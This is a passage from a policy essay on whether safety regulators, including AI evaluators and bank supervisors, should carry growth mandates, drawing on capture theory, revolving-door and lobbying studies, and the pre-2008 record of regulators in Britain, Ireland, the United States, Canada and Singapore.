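Biber adds a practical reason for agencies to concentrate on one mission. Governments often pay less than private firms for the same skills and can offer few bonuses, so agencies recruit people who believe in a particular purpose. This problem is acute for AI evaluators, because the companies whose models they test can offer them far more money. A tester who took a lower salary to work on preventing catastrophes may leave if the job turns into helping companies with standards.

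Staff who are attached to their agency's mission can also protect safety from a new growth goal. In an old agency, staff trained in one profession and used to one purpose may give a new duty little attention, as the Forest Service's foresters did with wildlife. Bank examiners or nuclear engineers who have worked on safety for decades might do the same with growth. Newer bodies have less of this protection. The American AI testing centre has had three names since its creation, and its staff have had little time to settle on a shared idea of their job.

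### Why a safety-only body may be too cautious

The best-known argument that regulators are too cautious concerns the approval of medicines. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Most of them were born outside the United States, where a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had held back approval. Parents could identify the drug that had harmed their children, but patients who die waiting for the FDA to approve a good drug usually don't know that it would have saved them. Legislators hold hearings about harmful drugs that were approved and rarely about good drugs that were delayed, so a reviewer who wants to avoid criticism asks for another trial.

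Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it were safe, but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 4,000 people before anyone noticed. A one-year trial would reveal the defect. Approving the drug now would save an expected 950 lives during that year and cause an expected 200 deaths, so requiring the trial would mean a net expected loss of 750 lives. The trial would be worth running only if the chance of a defect were above 20 per cent. But a reviewer who feared only the deaths that the public could trace to the FDA would demand it at any risk above zero, while one whose superiors looked only at approval times would never demand it.

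Congress has tried to address both errors. As Biber notes, the law requires the FDA to ensure that drugs are safe and effective and also to review them promptly. This is a kind of dual mandate, but the second goal also serves public health. Patients gain from prompt approval as much as drug companies do, and neither goal requires the FDA to consider whether the drug industry grows.

John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former business minister, find a similar bias higher up, among ministers and departments. Both have chaired large financial companies. They argue that British governments face constant pressure to regulate in response to events, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services and never appear in a department's budget. Ministers therefore treat regulation as a "free good", and rules accumulate without anyone checking whether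 they're worth their combined cost.

As evidence, they note that Britain has over 30 per cent more regulators than in 2000, and that the total length of the Acts of Parliament in force grew by about 80 per cent between 2000 and 2020, to 52.5 million words. These numbers are consistent with too much regulation, but also with Britain having started with too little, or with new industries having brought new dangers. Their survey evidence on compliance time is more telling, with the smallest firms spending about eighteen times as much time per employee as medium-sized firms. In *The Rise of the Regulators*, written for the think tank Policy Exchange, Vitali and Marsh (2024) describe the same process as a "risk aversion ratchet" and blame a political culture that puts too much weight on safety.

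A government could accept Kingman and Vadera's whole diagnosis and still leave a safety body with one goal, because their remedies do not depend on giving safety regulators a growth goal. They want to simplify regulators' duties and give much of the job of pushing back to other bodies. A Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government would challenge new rules from the start, and a statutory UK Innovation Office would run supervised trials of new products across all sectors.

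In November 2026 the government restored an executive of that name to cut the administrative burden on business by 25 per cent before the end of the Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). The Treasury expects this to save £5.6 billion a year. Administrative costs are the costs of showing that a firm complies, so cutting them can leave the rules themselves intact, but regulators also learn about dangers from the paperwork. Kingman and Vadera want the government to control the cost of meeting the rules themselves too. That would put a number on what each protection costs, but the benefits of many protections are much harder to count. They propose independent scrutiny of the evidence and a review of major measures within five years, which would help if the reviewers looked as hard for benefits as for costs. Farber (2026),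 in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, accuses American agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing.

### When each account is right

The two accounts differ on how much credit officials get for safety before they are given a growth goal. Suppose the public values a unit of safety effort at 1 and a unit of growth effort at 0.8, and the tasks compete as in the table. The best division for the public is then 0.8 of safety and 0.4 of growth. Officials who get full credit for safety and none for growth do too much safety work and no growth work, and a growth reward of 0.8 moves them to exactly the best division. Officials who get half credit for safety put only 0.5 into it, which is already too little, and the same growth reward cuts that to 0.13.

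How much credit regulators get for safety work probably depends on how long ago the last disaster happened. Soon after one, legislators and journalists watch the regulator closely, and officials have good reason to be too careful. After many quiet years, the regulator hears mostly from companies that want something from it. If a government introduces a growth mandate at that point, it does so when safety work earns the least credit.

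The size of the possible harm matters as well. If the hidden defect in the drug would kill 40,000 people instead of 4,000, the extra trial becomes worthwhile once the chance of a defect reaches about 2.4 per cent, rather than 20 per cent. Caution that is wasteful for an ordinary medicine can be sensible for a reactor, or for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Such disasters are also rare, so officials get little credit for preventing them. The harm from delay varies too. A year's wait for a cancer drug leads to deaths, while a month's wait for a slightly better chatbot mostly costs its developer money.

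Some mistakes come from ignorance instead of bias. Pirrong (2026) argues in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that AI developers know far more about the risks of their models than any regulator would, so a regulator would block harmless things and permit harmful ones. He prefers to let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, but this works less well when a company couldn't afford the damages. Regulators' ignorance doesn't justify a growth mandate, which would make officials more inclined to say yes without improving their knowledge of the risks. Better technical staff and fuller access to the companies' models would reduce both kinds of mistake.

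Whether safety and growth compete also depends on what ministers ask for. A duty to publish clear guidance can serve both, because companies that understand the rules break them less often and get to market sooner. A duty to decide every application within 30 days is harmless for routine cases, but a difficult case may need two more weeks of testing than the deadline allows.

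## What is regulatory capture, and does a growth mandate make it easier?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses its influence to shift regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A growth mandate can make this easier because it gives officials a lawful reason to grant what companies ask for. It also makes capture harder to prove, since an official who has given in to a company looks much like one who is carrying out the mandate.

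### How the theory developed

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, Bernstein (1955) described a life cycle of American regulatory commissions. Reformers campaign for years to get a commission. In its youth it is energetic but inexperienced. The public then turns to other matters, the commission settles into a routine, and in old age it mostly protects the firms it regulates.

One inspiration for this idea was an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator, because the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would come to see things the railroads' way as it got older. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, as Carpenter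 and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. An ageing agency may also recover. In a model by Weingast (1978), producers dominate an agency once its work stops winning votes, and politicians can revive it when the public takes an interest again.

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, so a regulator may never have been independent. One of his examples was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 a person, too little for most voters to study the subject or change their vote over it. Each oil company had far more at stake, and there were few enough companies to organise. When a few gain a lot from a policy and many lose a little each, politicians hear mostly from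 the winners. Stigler thought the industry wanted quotas instead of cash because new refiners could have claimed a share of any subsidy.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. In the early 1930s, states with shorter railroad hauls, where trucks competed most with trains, set lower weight limits on trucks, and Stigler took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on that influence, which is that sparsely populated states have both longer rail routes and less reason to fear heavy trucks. Stigler's theory also fitted poorly with events later in the 1970s, when the United States began to deregulate airlines and trucking.

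Still, one of his closing remarks applies to growth mandates. He wrote that economists who criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission for helping railroads might as well criticize a grocer for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he wrote, one would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads. A growth mandate does the reverse by giving officials credit for the industry's success.

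Sam Peltzman gave the public more weight in a 1976 article. In Carrigan and Coglianese's summary, the regulator in his theory seeks as much political support as possible from all interested groups, so no group gets everything it wants. Suppose the regulator sets a price. A small cut from the industry's most profitable price costs the companies almost nothing, because profits barely change near their peak, but every customer gains. A regulator who wants support from both sides will therefore set the price below that level. How far below depends on how strongly each side reacts, so capture is a matter of degree and gets worse when customers stop paying attention. A growth mandate tilts this balance towards the industry even if the industry's lobbyists do nothing new.

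Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), traced capture to information that only the firm and the agency hold. The agency can't invent findings, but it can hide from legislators what it learns about the firm, so the firm has a reason to buy its silence. If legislators could see everything the agency saw, the firm would have no reason to do so.

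Suppose an examiner discovers losses that a bank has not reported, and keeping them quiet would be worth $1 million to the bank. The bank can't safely pay cash, but it can offer favours such as a future job. Favours are less efficient than cash, so suppose the bank must spend five dollars to give the examiner one dollar of benefit. It can then offer at most $200,000 worth of benefit. Legislators can prevent the deal by making honest reporting worth more than that to the examiner, through pay, promotion or the risk of exposure. They can also make silence less valuable to the bank, for example by using rules that depend less on the examiner's findings. Now suppose the examiner's superiors also give credit for keeping the bank lending, and the examiner values that credit at $50,000. Honest reporting must then be worth more than $250,000 to the examiner, because the growth goal adds to the reward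 for staying silent.

In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak describes "cultural capture", which involves no exchange of favours. Officials come to share the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing, because they identify with its people, respect their status or meet them often. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, describe a similar process. Regulators who regularly meet people from the firms they regulate, and rarely meet members of the public, may come to believe that whatever is good for the industry is good for everyone. Igan and Lambert add that this is hard or even impossible to measure. Regular contact with industry is part of the American AI testing centre's job.

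### Why following a growth mandate is not capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture too readily. A regulator may help an industry by mistake or by coincidence, or because a policy that serves the public also suits the firms. In their view, anyone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss say the American airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, comes closest to meeting this test, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

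One examiner would rate the regional bank with risky office loans a 2, and another would rate it a 3, the worse score. Suppose the bank's managers lobby the supervisor and the bank gets the 2. If the supervisor has only a safety goal, a critic can cite the statute to define the public interest, compare the bank with others that got a 2, and look for meetings or messages that explain the difference.

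If growth is an equal objective, every step of proving capture is harder. The statute now treats the region's supply of credit as part of the public interest, so the critic has to argue against the legislature's own definition. The gentler score may be what legislators wanted. And because the mandate and the lobbying both favor leniency, the critic can't easily tell which one led to the score of 2. If the supervisor gave that score because the law makes lending a goal, the supervisor was obeying the law, and the charge of capture would be wrong even if the bank later failed.

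A growth mandate also lets lobbyists argue openly for leniency on economic grounds. An examiner whose only goal is safety has to hide the reason if he gives a bank a generous score because the region needs credit. Under a growth mandate, he can record that reason in the file. A colleague who thinks the score is too generous then has no misconduct to report, and a court that checks whether officials considered only lawful factors will find nothing wrong.

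An open mandate has an advantage over private pressure because voters can read the statute and elect people to repeal it. Carpenter and Moss call industry influence that weakens or removes rules "corrosive capture." They think deregulation is less likely to count as capture if voters have approved it through elections than if an agency starts it on its own.

However, the industry may have obtained the mandate in the first place. Carpenter and Moss apply their definition to legislatures as well as agencies, and note that once a statute favours an industry, other groups find it very hard to steer the agency back. If banks lobby for a growth clause that leaves the public worse off, they have captured the legislature, even though the officials who later apply the clause are only obeying the law. A researcher who studied only the officials' decisions would miss this, because the lobbying happened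 before the law passed.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, cultural capture occurs only if firms deliberately set out to shape officials' outlook. If a growth mandate puts officials in daily contact with companies and their outlook changes without firms intending it, that isn't capture by this standard, but their safety work may suffer just as much. Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard may miss some real cases.

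Some growth goals could even make capture harder. Officials responsible for the growth of the whole economy have a reason to resist rules that protect established firms from newcomers. Peltzman has pointed out that rules can favour large firms even if they improve safety (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). One example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis. Large banks could afford to comply, and many smaller ones left the market.

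In the early 1960s, Bernstein also came to doubt that regulators could keep regulation and promotion apart, writing in *The Regulatory Process* that there was remarkably little evidence for the distinction and that it might disappear where a technology was new and untested. He gave the Atomic Energy Commission as an example of a safety regulator whose idea of the public interest tended to match the firms' own interest, since no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor. But a firm's interest in safety covers only the losses it would bear itself. Others bear the rest, as depositors or their insurer do when a bank's losses exceed its capital.

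### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The most discussed channel of capture is the "revolving door", through which staff move between regulators and the firms they regulate. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* explains that critics fear officials who want industry jobs will signal this by being lenient, and will use their inside knowledge once they have moved. However, an official might also impress future employers by being strict and well informed.

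In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared these explanations using the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They measured strictness by the number of severe formal actions, such as orders to stop a practice, that each regulator took in each state and year. More officials moved to the industry in times and places where enforcement was heavy, the opposite of what we would expect if they traded leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which officials learn difficult rules and banks then pay for that knowledge. This would also distort regulation, because officials would have a reason to make rules too complicated.

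They call this evidence "admittedly naïve". Totals for a whole state can't show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank, and banks in trouble may simply hire more people who understand enforcement. The CVs also show that regulators find it hard to keep staff. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64 per cent of those who started two decades later did, and better-educated staff left sooner.

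Shive and Forster, in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to their industry, on the day they announced the hire. Investors might have expected the hires to bring either favours or expertise. In the next quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average level. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size. These effects did not appear when firms hired executives who had no regulatory experience or came from an agency that did not regulate them.

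Shive and Forster's findings suggest that firms often hire former regulators to help them become safer, perhaps because a regulator told them to. They also found little sign that regulators took fewer actions or imposed lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they conclude only that any trading of favours is "not flagrant". Their data would not show a generous CAMELS rating, because supervisors keep those ratings confidential, and that is the kind of leniency a growth mandate would be most likely to encourage.

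Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang studied regulators' whole careers and found that officials who moved between the public and private sectors issued more enforcement actions than those who did not. These officials also oversaw more rules, and more complicated ones. Simple capture would predict the opposite, but the pattern may arise because agencies give their most demanding jobs to people companies also want to hire.

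Brezis and Cariolle found a different kind of harm when they tracked moves between regulators and the 20 biggest diversified American banks. The top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most valuable knowledge and connections, which gave those banks more influence than their rivals. *The revolving door*, a review by Zheng, reports that a growing number of studies find no conclusive capture effect, or find that the prospect of an industry job makes regulators more aggressive. The studies described here weaken the idea that officials usually go easy on firms in return for jobs, but none of them compares regulators with and without a growth mandate.

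### Do banks that lobby get gentler treatment?

The evidence that lobbying softens enforcement is stronger. Lambert (2018), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, studied commercial and savings banks in the United States around the 2008 financial crisis and found that banks that lobbied were 44.7 per cent less likely to face a severe enforcement action. If 10 in 100 banks that did not lobby faced one, between five and six in 100 otherwise similar banks that lobbied would. Lambert used statistical methods designed to account for the possibility that banks lobby because they already expect trouble.

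Regulators may have treated lobbying banks more gently because lobbyists gave them useful information about sound banks. Lambert therefore checked whether the lobbying banks were sound. In his summary for the Cato Institute, he reports that their risk of default was 12 per cent higher and their return on assets almost 50 per cent lower. They had also grown faster before the crisis and had more bad loans after it. He concludes that capture fits these facts better, but says he can't rule out that information played some role.

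Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023) defend the other explanation in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*. They argue that if lobbying protected wrongdoers, wrongdoers would lobby most, and a sensible regulator would investigate lobbying banks first. In their model, a bank instead lobbies to show the regulator, for example, how well it manages risk. The regulator can then spend less effort on banks whose violations would do little harm, or that it can easily deter, and more on the others.

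They tested this on 173 large American bank holding companies. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions among companies with strong corporate governance, but with more among those with weak governance. This is hard to explain if lobbying simply buys leniency, because badly run banks should be just as willing to pay. But earlier research they cite suggests that well-governed banks also tend to have stronger incentives to take risks, so good governance is an uncertain sign of safety. Their model also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, so it can show how lobbying might be harmless but not how often it is harmless.

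Banks spend little on lobbying compared with what is at stake. Igan and Lambert count $1.2 billion of registered lobbying by American banks from 1998 to 2016, which is probably an underestimate. Citigroup spent $5.47 million in 2016 and reported $17 billion in revenue for the last quarter of that year. Igan and Lambert suggest that banks need to spend little because they are well organised, face little organised opposition, and often have to give an official only one decisive piece of information. A bank might tell a regulator, for example, that strict supervision could drive banks to another supervisor. Under a growth mandate, a warning that a decision would reduce lending could be just as decisive, and officials would have a duty to consider it.

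### AI companies and the rules they propose

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influenced American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Some also mentioned companies' influence over academic research and officials' respect for successful technologists, one of Kwak's routes to cultural capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Their answers show which channels insiders had noticed, but not how much each had changed policy. The interviews also took place before Howard Lutnick gave the American testing centre its list of tasks for helping industry.

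Others fear that safety rules will serve the largest companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to capture. AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, a few companies control most of the resources, and those companies know much more than officials do. Officials who recognise how little they know ask the companies for help. An evaluator has the same problem if it can learn about a model only through a confidential agreement with the developer. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, its silence is valuable to the developer because few outsiders could discover what it left out.

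*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture to argue against a central AI regulator. It also notes that AI threatens the economic interests of powerful groups outside the industry, including lawyers, media companies, health-care providers and universities. If these groups captured an AI regulator, it would probably be too strict, and a growth mandate could help offset that.

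The clearest recent example of an AI company trying to shape the law is a draft federal bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risks. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

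To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, as it then stood, would have overridden similar state laws but would not have included the restriction on suspending models.

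Hashim thinks the bill puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of its concern for safety, though he praises its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He notes that the executive branch had recently targeted the company. This suggests a more sympathetic reason for the court procedure, because a government that could block models on its own authority could use that power to punish companies it disliked. But a judge could guard against such abuse and still weigh the danger of leaving a model in use, so this reason doesn't justify the one-sided instruction to the court. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

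By Carpenter and Moss's test, the episode is an attempt to influence policy and not yet a case of capture. The industry has clearly acted, and critics have said what they think the public interest requires, but policy has not changed because Congress has not adopted the bill. If Congress did adopt it, the court clause would matter most. The clause resembles a duty to have regard to growth, but it applies to judges instead of regulators and covers only the costs of a ban. A judge could follow it as written and let a dangerous model stay on sale partly because a ban would ruin its developer.

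## What happened to financial regulators told to support their industry before 2008?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, British and Irish law required bank supervisors to consider the industry's prospects as well as its safety. Large banks collapsed in both countries, and both parliaments then repealed the duty. In the United States, an agency that both promoted and regulated savings-and-loan associations let hundreds of insolvent ones stay open in the 1980s. Yet Canada and Singapore gave their supervisors similar duties and their banks came through 2008 well, while supervisors without such a duty failed elsewhere. The official inquiries mostly blame political pressure and mistaken beliefs about finance, and say much less about the wording of the statutes.

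### Britain's duty to consider competitiveness

From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised nearly all of British finance, from the largest banks to small mortgage brokers. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave it four objectives, which concerned confidence in the financial system, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and financial crime. The Act also required the FSA to consider other matters, including innovation and "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". The FSA only had to take competitiveness into account, not pursue it as an objective, but financial stability was not an objective either until Parliament added it in 2010.

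Ministers asked for more than the Act required. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised businesses "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that heavy-handed supervision by the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure him that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object, according to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). By comparison, Adair Turner, a later FSA chairman, noted in *The Turner Review* (2009) that a single American agency kept more than 30 examiners on site at Citibank.

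With so few people, the FSA had to trust the banks. It set broad principles, reviewed each large bank's main risks about every two years, and left the bank's own managers and control staff to deal with most of what it found. In 2006 it introduced the "regulatory dividend", under which well-run and cooperative firms could expect lower capital requirements and fewer risk assessments. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) received this treatment in 2006 and 2007. The FSA later called the policy flawed because it rewarded firms for behaviour that should have been the minimum.

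Northern Rock was the first large British bank to fail in the financial crisis. It made mortgage loans and funded most of them by borrowing in financial markets, which froze in August 2007. In September the Bank of England gave it emergency support, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008. A few months before the run, the FSA had let Northern Rock use its own models to calculate its risks, which reduced the capital it needed and allowed it to raise its dividend.

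RBS, a much larger bank, led the 2007 takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after receiving inside information that amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". It did not need the FSA's approval for the bid. The FSA later estimated that at the end of 2007 RBS had core capital of about 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, under the stricter definition regulators adopted after the crisis. The new rules require a bank like RBS to hold at least 9.5 per cent in normal times. The government had to put £45.5 billion into RBS, and by December 2011 its stake was worth about £20 billion.

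The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had not given any of the largest British banks its "high" risk rating until May 2008. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* concluded that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks. Its supervision of Northern Rock and RBS failed for different reasons. FSA staff did not follow the agency's procedures when supervising Northern Rock, but they mostly followed them with RBS, where the procedures themselves were the problem. A growth mandate could help explain why senior officials designed such a light system, but it doesn't explain well why staff neglected that system.

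The UK government that took office in 2010 proposed to break up the FSA. In its July 2010 consultation, it said the case for making competitiveness and innovation part of a safety regulator's job needed to be reconsidered. It cited a "strong argument" that excessive concern for competitiveness had encouraged general acceptance of light-touch regulation. It also thought that the wish to support innovation at all costs had stopped regulators from looking hard enough at complex new products. The government acknowledged in its summary of responses that a large proportion of respondents still wanted to keep this duty, but answered that each new regulator should have a single statutory objective.

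The *Financial Services Act 2012* replaced the part of the 2000 Act that contained the duty. It created the Prudential Regulation Authority to supervise the safety of banks and insurers, and renamed the FSA the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In 2019 Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, recalled that the FSA had been required to consider competitiveness and "it didn't end well, for anyone". The Transparency Task Force's *TTF Response to HM Treasury Proposals on the Future Regulatory Framework* (2022) quoted his remark in opposing the government's plan to bring the idea back. Parliament approved the plan in 2023, making competitiveness a secondary objective.

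### Ireland's duty to promote the industry

Irish law went further than British law by telling the central bank to promote the development of the country's financial services industry. This objective was secondary, because the bank could pursue it only in ways that did not affect its contribution to financial stability.

From 2003 the Financial Regulator, an autonomous part of the central bank, supervised Ireland's banks. It had no more than two people on each major bank. Like the FSA, it checked whether a bank had sound governance and then trusted the bank's decisions about risk. It therefore rarely examined the collateral for the banks' huge loans to property developers. In one important case it found serious weaknesses at a lender and wrote to the lender about them for years, but they were still there when the crisis came. Before 2008 it did not penalise any bank for breaking a safety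 rule.

Officials also described the regulator's approach as user-friendly in presentations meant to attract foreign business to Dublin. Patrick Neary, who became head of the regulator in 2006, praised a "strong, credible and supportive regulatory regime" in his first speech in the job, according to *Cantillon*, a business column in The Irish Times. The regulator planned two measures setting out what it expected from bank directors, but dropped both after the industry lobbied against them.

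The clearest sign that the promotion goal affected a safety decision came in 2006, when house prices were booming. Irish officials considered making banks hold more capital against mortgages that covered nearly the whole price of a home. They worried that tough action would make Irish-owned banks lose market share or set off a fall in property prices. They eventually raised the requirement modestly after a long and difficult debate. The worry about market share had little basis, because most foreign banks in Ireland operated through local subsidiaries that would have faced the same rule.

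In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed the liabilities of the country's main banks, and it later put about €64 billion into them, more than a third of a year's economic output. *The Regling-Watson Report* found that the crisis had global influences but was in crucial ways "home-made". The finance minister also asked the central bank's governor, who had taken over after the crisis, to investigate. His inquiry found that supervisors had been too deferential, had too few staff and were unwilling to act against the mood of the time. It also criticised them for giving undue weight to the competitive position of Irish banks and to encouraging the industry, "even at the expense of prudential considerations".

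The Oireachtas' *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, also criticised the regulator's "light touch", but it put great emphasis on how few people had tested the belief that property prices would level off gently in a "soft landing". Government policy made the boom worse. Ministers gave tax breaks for construction and came to depend on revenue from property sales, so a supervisor who tried to slow lending would have threatened the public finances as well as the banks.

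The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, removed the central bank's promotion duty in 2010. William Fry's *Central Bank Reform Act* (2010), a law firm's summary, said this would let the bank concentrate on regulation. The Department of Finance said the duty was inconsistent with the bank's stronger focus on regulation. However, the case for reform made in the Oireachtas (2010) was still partly about helping the industry succeed, with sound regulation described as essential to a "sustainable and dynamic financial services industry".

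### The agency that fostered and policed American savings and loans

Savings-and-loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits from American households and used them to make long-term mortgage loans. Congress created the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1932, during the Depression, to support this lending. The Board chartered thrifts, examined them and managed the fund that insured their deposits. It also oversaw twelve regional banks that lent to thrifts, and a 1933 law authorised it to promote and develop thrifts. Nobody ranked these tasks, so promoting thrifts was in effect as important as the others.

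The arrangement worked while interest rates were stable. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, rates rose so far that thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. By 1983, many were insolvent, and paying off their insured depositors would have cost roughly $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only about $6 billion.

The Board responded by relaxing its standards. It cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent to 4 per cent in 1980 and to 3 per cent in 1982. It also changed the accounting rules so that thrifts could spread losses over many years. New thrifts had twenty years to build up to the full requirement, so a new thrift needed capital of only 0.15 per cent of its assets in its first year. With $2 million of its owners' money, it could grow to $1.3 billion in assets.

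Forbearance was especially dangerous here because owners with no capital left could gamble without risking any more of their own money. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and its loans are worth $90 million. If the Board closes it, the insurance fund pays $10 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners can put the thrift's money into a property scheme that has a one-in-four chance of gaining $30 million and otherwise loses $30 million. If the scheme succeeds, the owners have $20 million, so the gamble is worth an average of $5 million to them. If it fails, the fund must pay $40 million, so the fund's expected cost rises from $10 million to $30 million.

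Many thrifts took gambles like this, helped by a 1982 law that let them do more commercial lending, and some owners committed fraud. More than a thousand thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995. The clean-up cost about $153 billion, including about $124 billion from taxpayers. Forbearance can't account for the whole difference from $25 billion, because some of the $153 billion would have been lost even if the Board had acted in 1983, and a later collapse in property prices added to the cost.

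The Board's double role was only one reason it let insolvent thrifts stay open. It also lacked the money to close them, which would have cost several times what the insurance fund held. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for $15 billion for the fund, the industry lobbied for less, and in 1987 Congress approved $10.8 billion and told the Board to be patient with thrifts in depressed regions.

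The Board did not always side with the industry. Edwin Gray, a former thrift executive who chaired it from 1983 to 1987, tried to raise capital standards and asked for more examiners. The White House budget office refused to pay for them. Gray then moved the examiners to the twelve regional banks, which were exempt from federal limits on pay and staff numbers, and roughly doubled their number. But this meant the examiners worked for banks owned by the thrifts they examined.

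Politicians also intervened directly. In 1987 five senators who had received donations through Charles Keating, the owner of Lincoln Savings, met Gray and then the San Francisco examiners who wanted to act against the thrift. Gray's successor took the case away from San Francisco. The government seized Lincoln in 1989, and its failure cost the public about $3 billion.

Congress abolished the Board that year. The FDIC took over the insurance of thrift deposits, a separate housing finance board took over the regional banks, and a new Office of Thrift Supervision took over supervision. This separated support for home lending from checks on thrifts' safety. The British and Irish reforms separated industry support from supervision by repealing a clause.

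### Canada and Singapore

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has a duty much like the FSA's. By law it must protect depositors and other creditors while having due regard to the need for institutions to "compete effectively and take reasonable risks". The law also accounts for the fact that firms can fail, so OSFI does not have to prevent every failure. Parliament has kept these provisions since the 1990s.

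No Canadian bank failed in 2008 or needed government capital. A public agency did help the banks keep lending by buying about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from them, but they still did far better than the British banks.

Turner's comparison found that OSFI supervised in much the same way as the FSA, with few supervisors per bank and little checking of individual loans. He suggested that two firm rules may have mattered more than the style of supervision. OSFI limited banks' total assets to a multiple of their capital, however low their models rated the risk. Canadian law also required insurance on any mortgage with a deposit of less than 20 per cent of the price. By one estimate, 2.5 per cent of Canadian mortgages were subprime (made to borrowers with weak credit), against about 20 per cent of new American ones in 2006.

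OSFI also expected banks to hold more capital than the international minimum. A few large banks dominated the market, earned steady profits at home and had less reason to take risks abroad. But in August 2007, a C$32 billion Canadian market in short-term debt, much of it backed by complex credit products, froze. Critics partly blamed OSFI because it had not required banks to hold capital against some of the emergency credit lines meant to support the market.

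Singapore has a much stronger growth mandate. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and supervises all of finance. By law, its main goals include growing Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre and fostering a sound and reputable one. MAS says that separate departments handle development work and the supervision of firms, and that supervision comes first if the two conflict. But both sets of departments report to the same managing director, and a senior minister usually chairs the board.

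Singapore's banks also got through 2008 without failures or public capital, although the government guaranteed all bank deposits for about two years. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) had set minimum capital requirements above the international standard. Its growth goal gave it a reason to be strict, because to attract foreigners' money, a small country has to convince them it will be safe there.

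MAS's failures have mostly involved how banks treated customers and whose money they accepted. About 10,000 people bought more than S$500 million of complicated notes linked to Lehman Brothers, the American bank that collapsed in 2008, and many lost most of their money. MAS later banned ten firms from selling such notes for between six months and two years.

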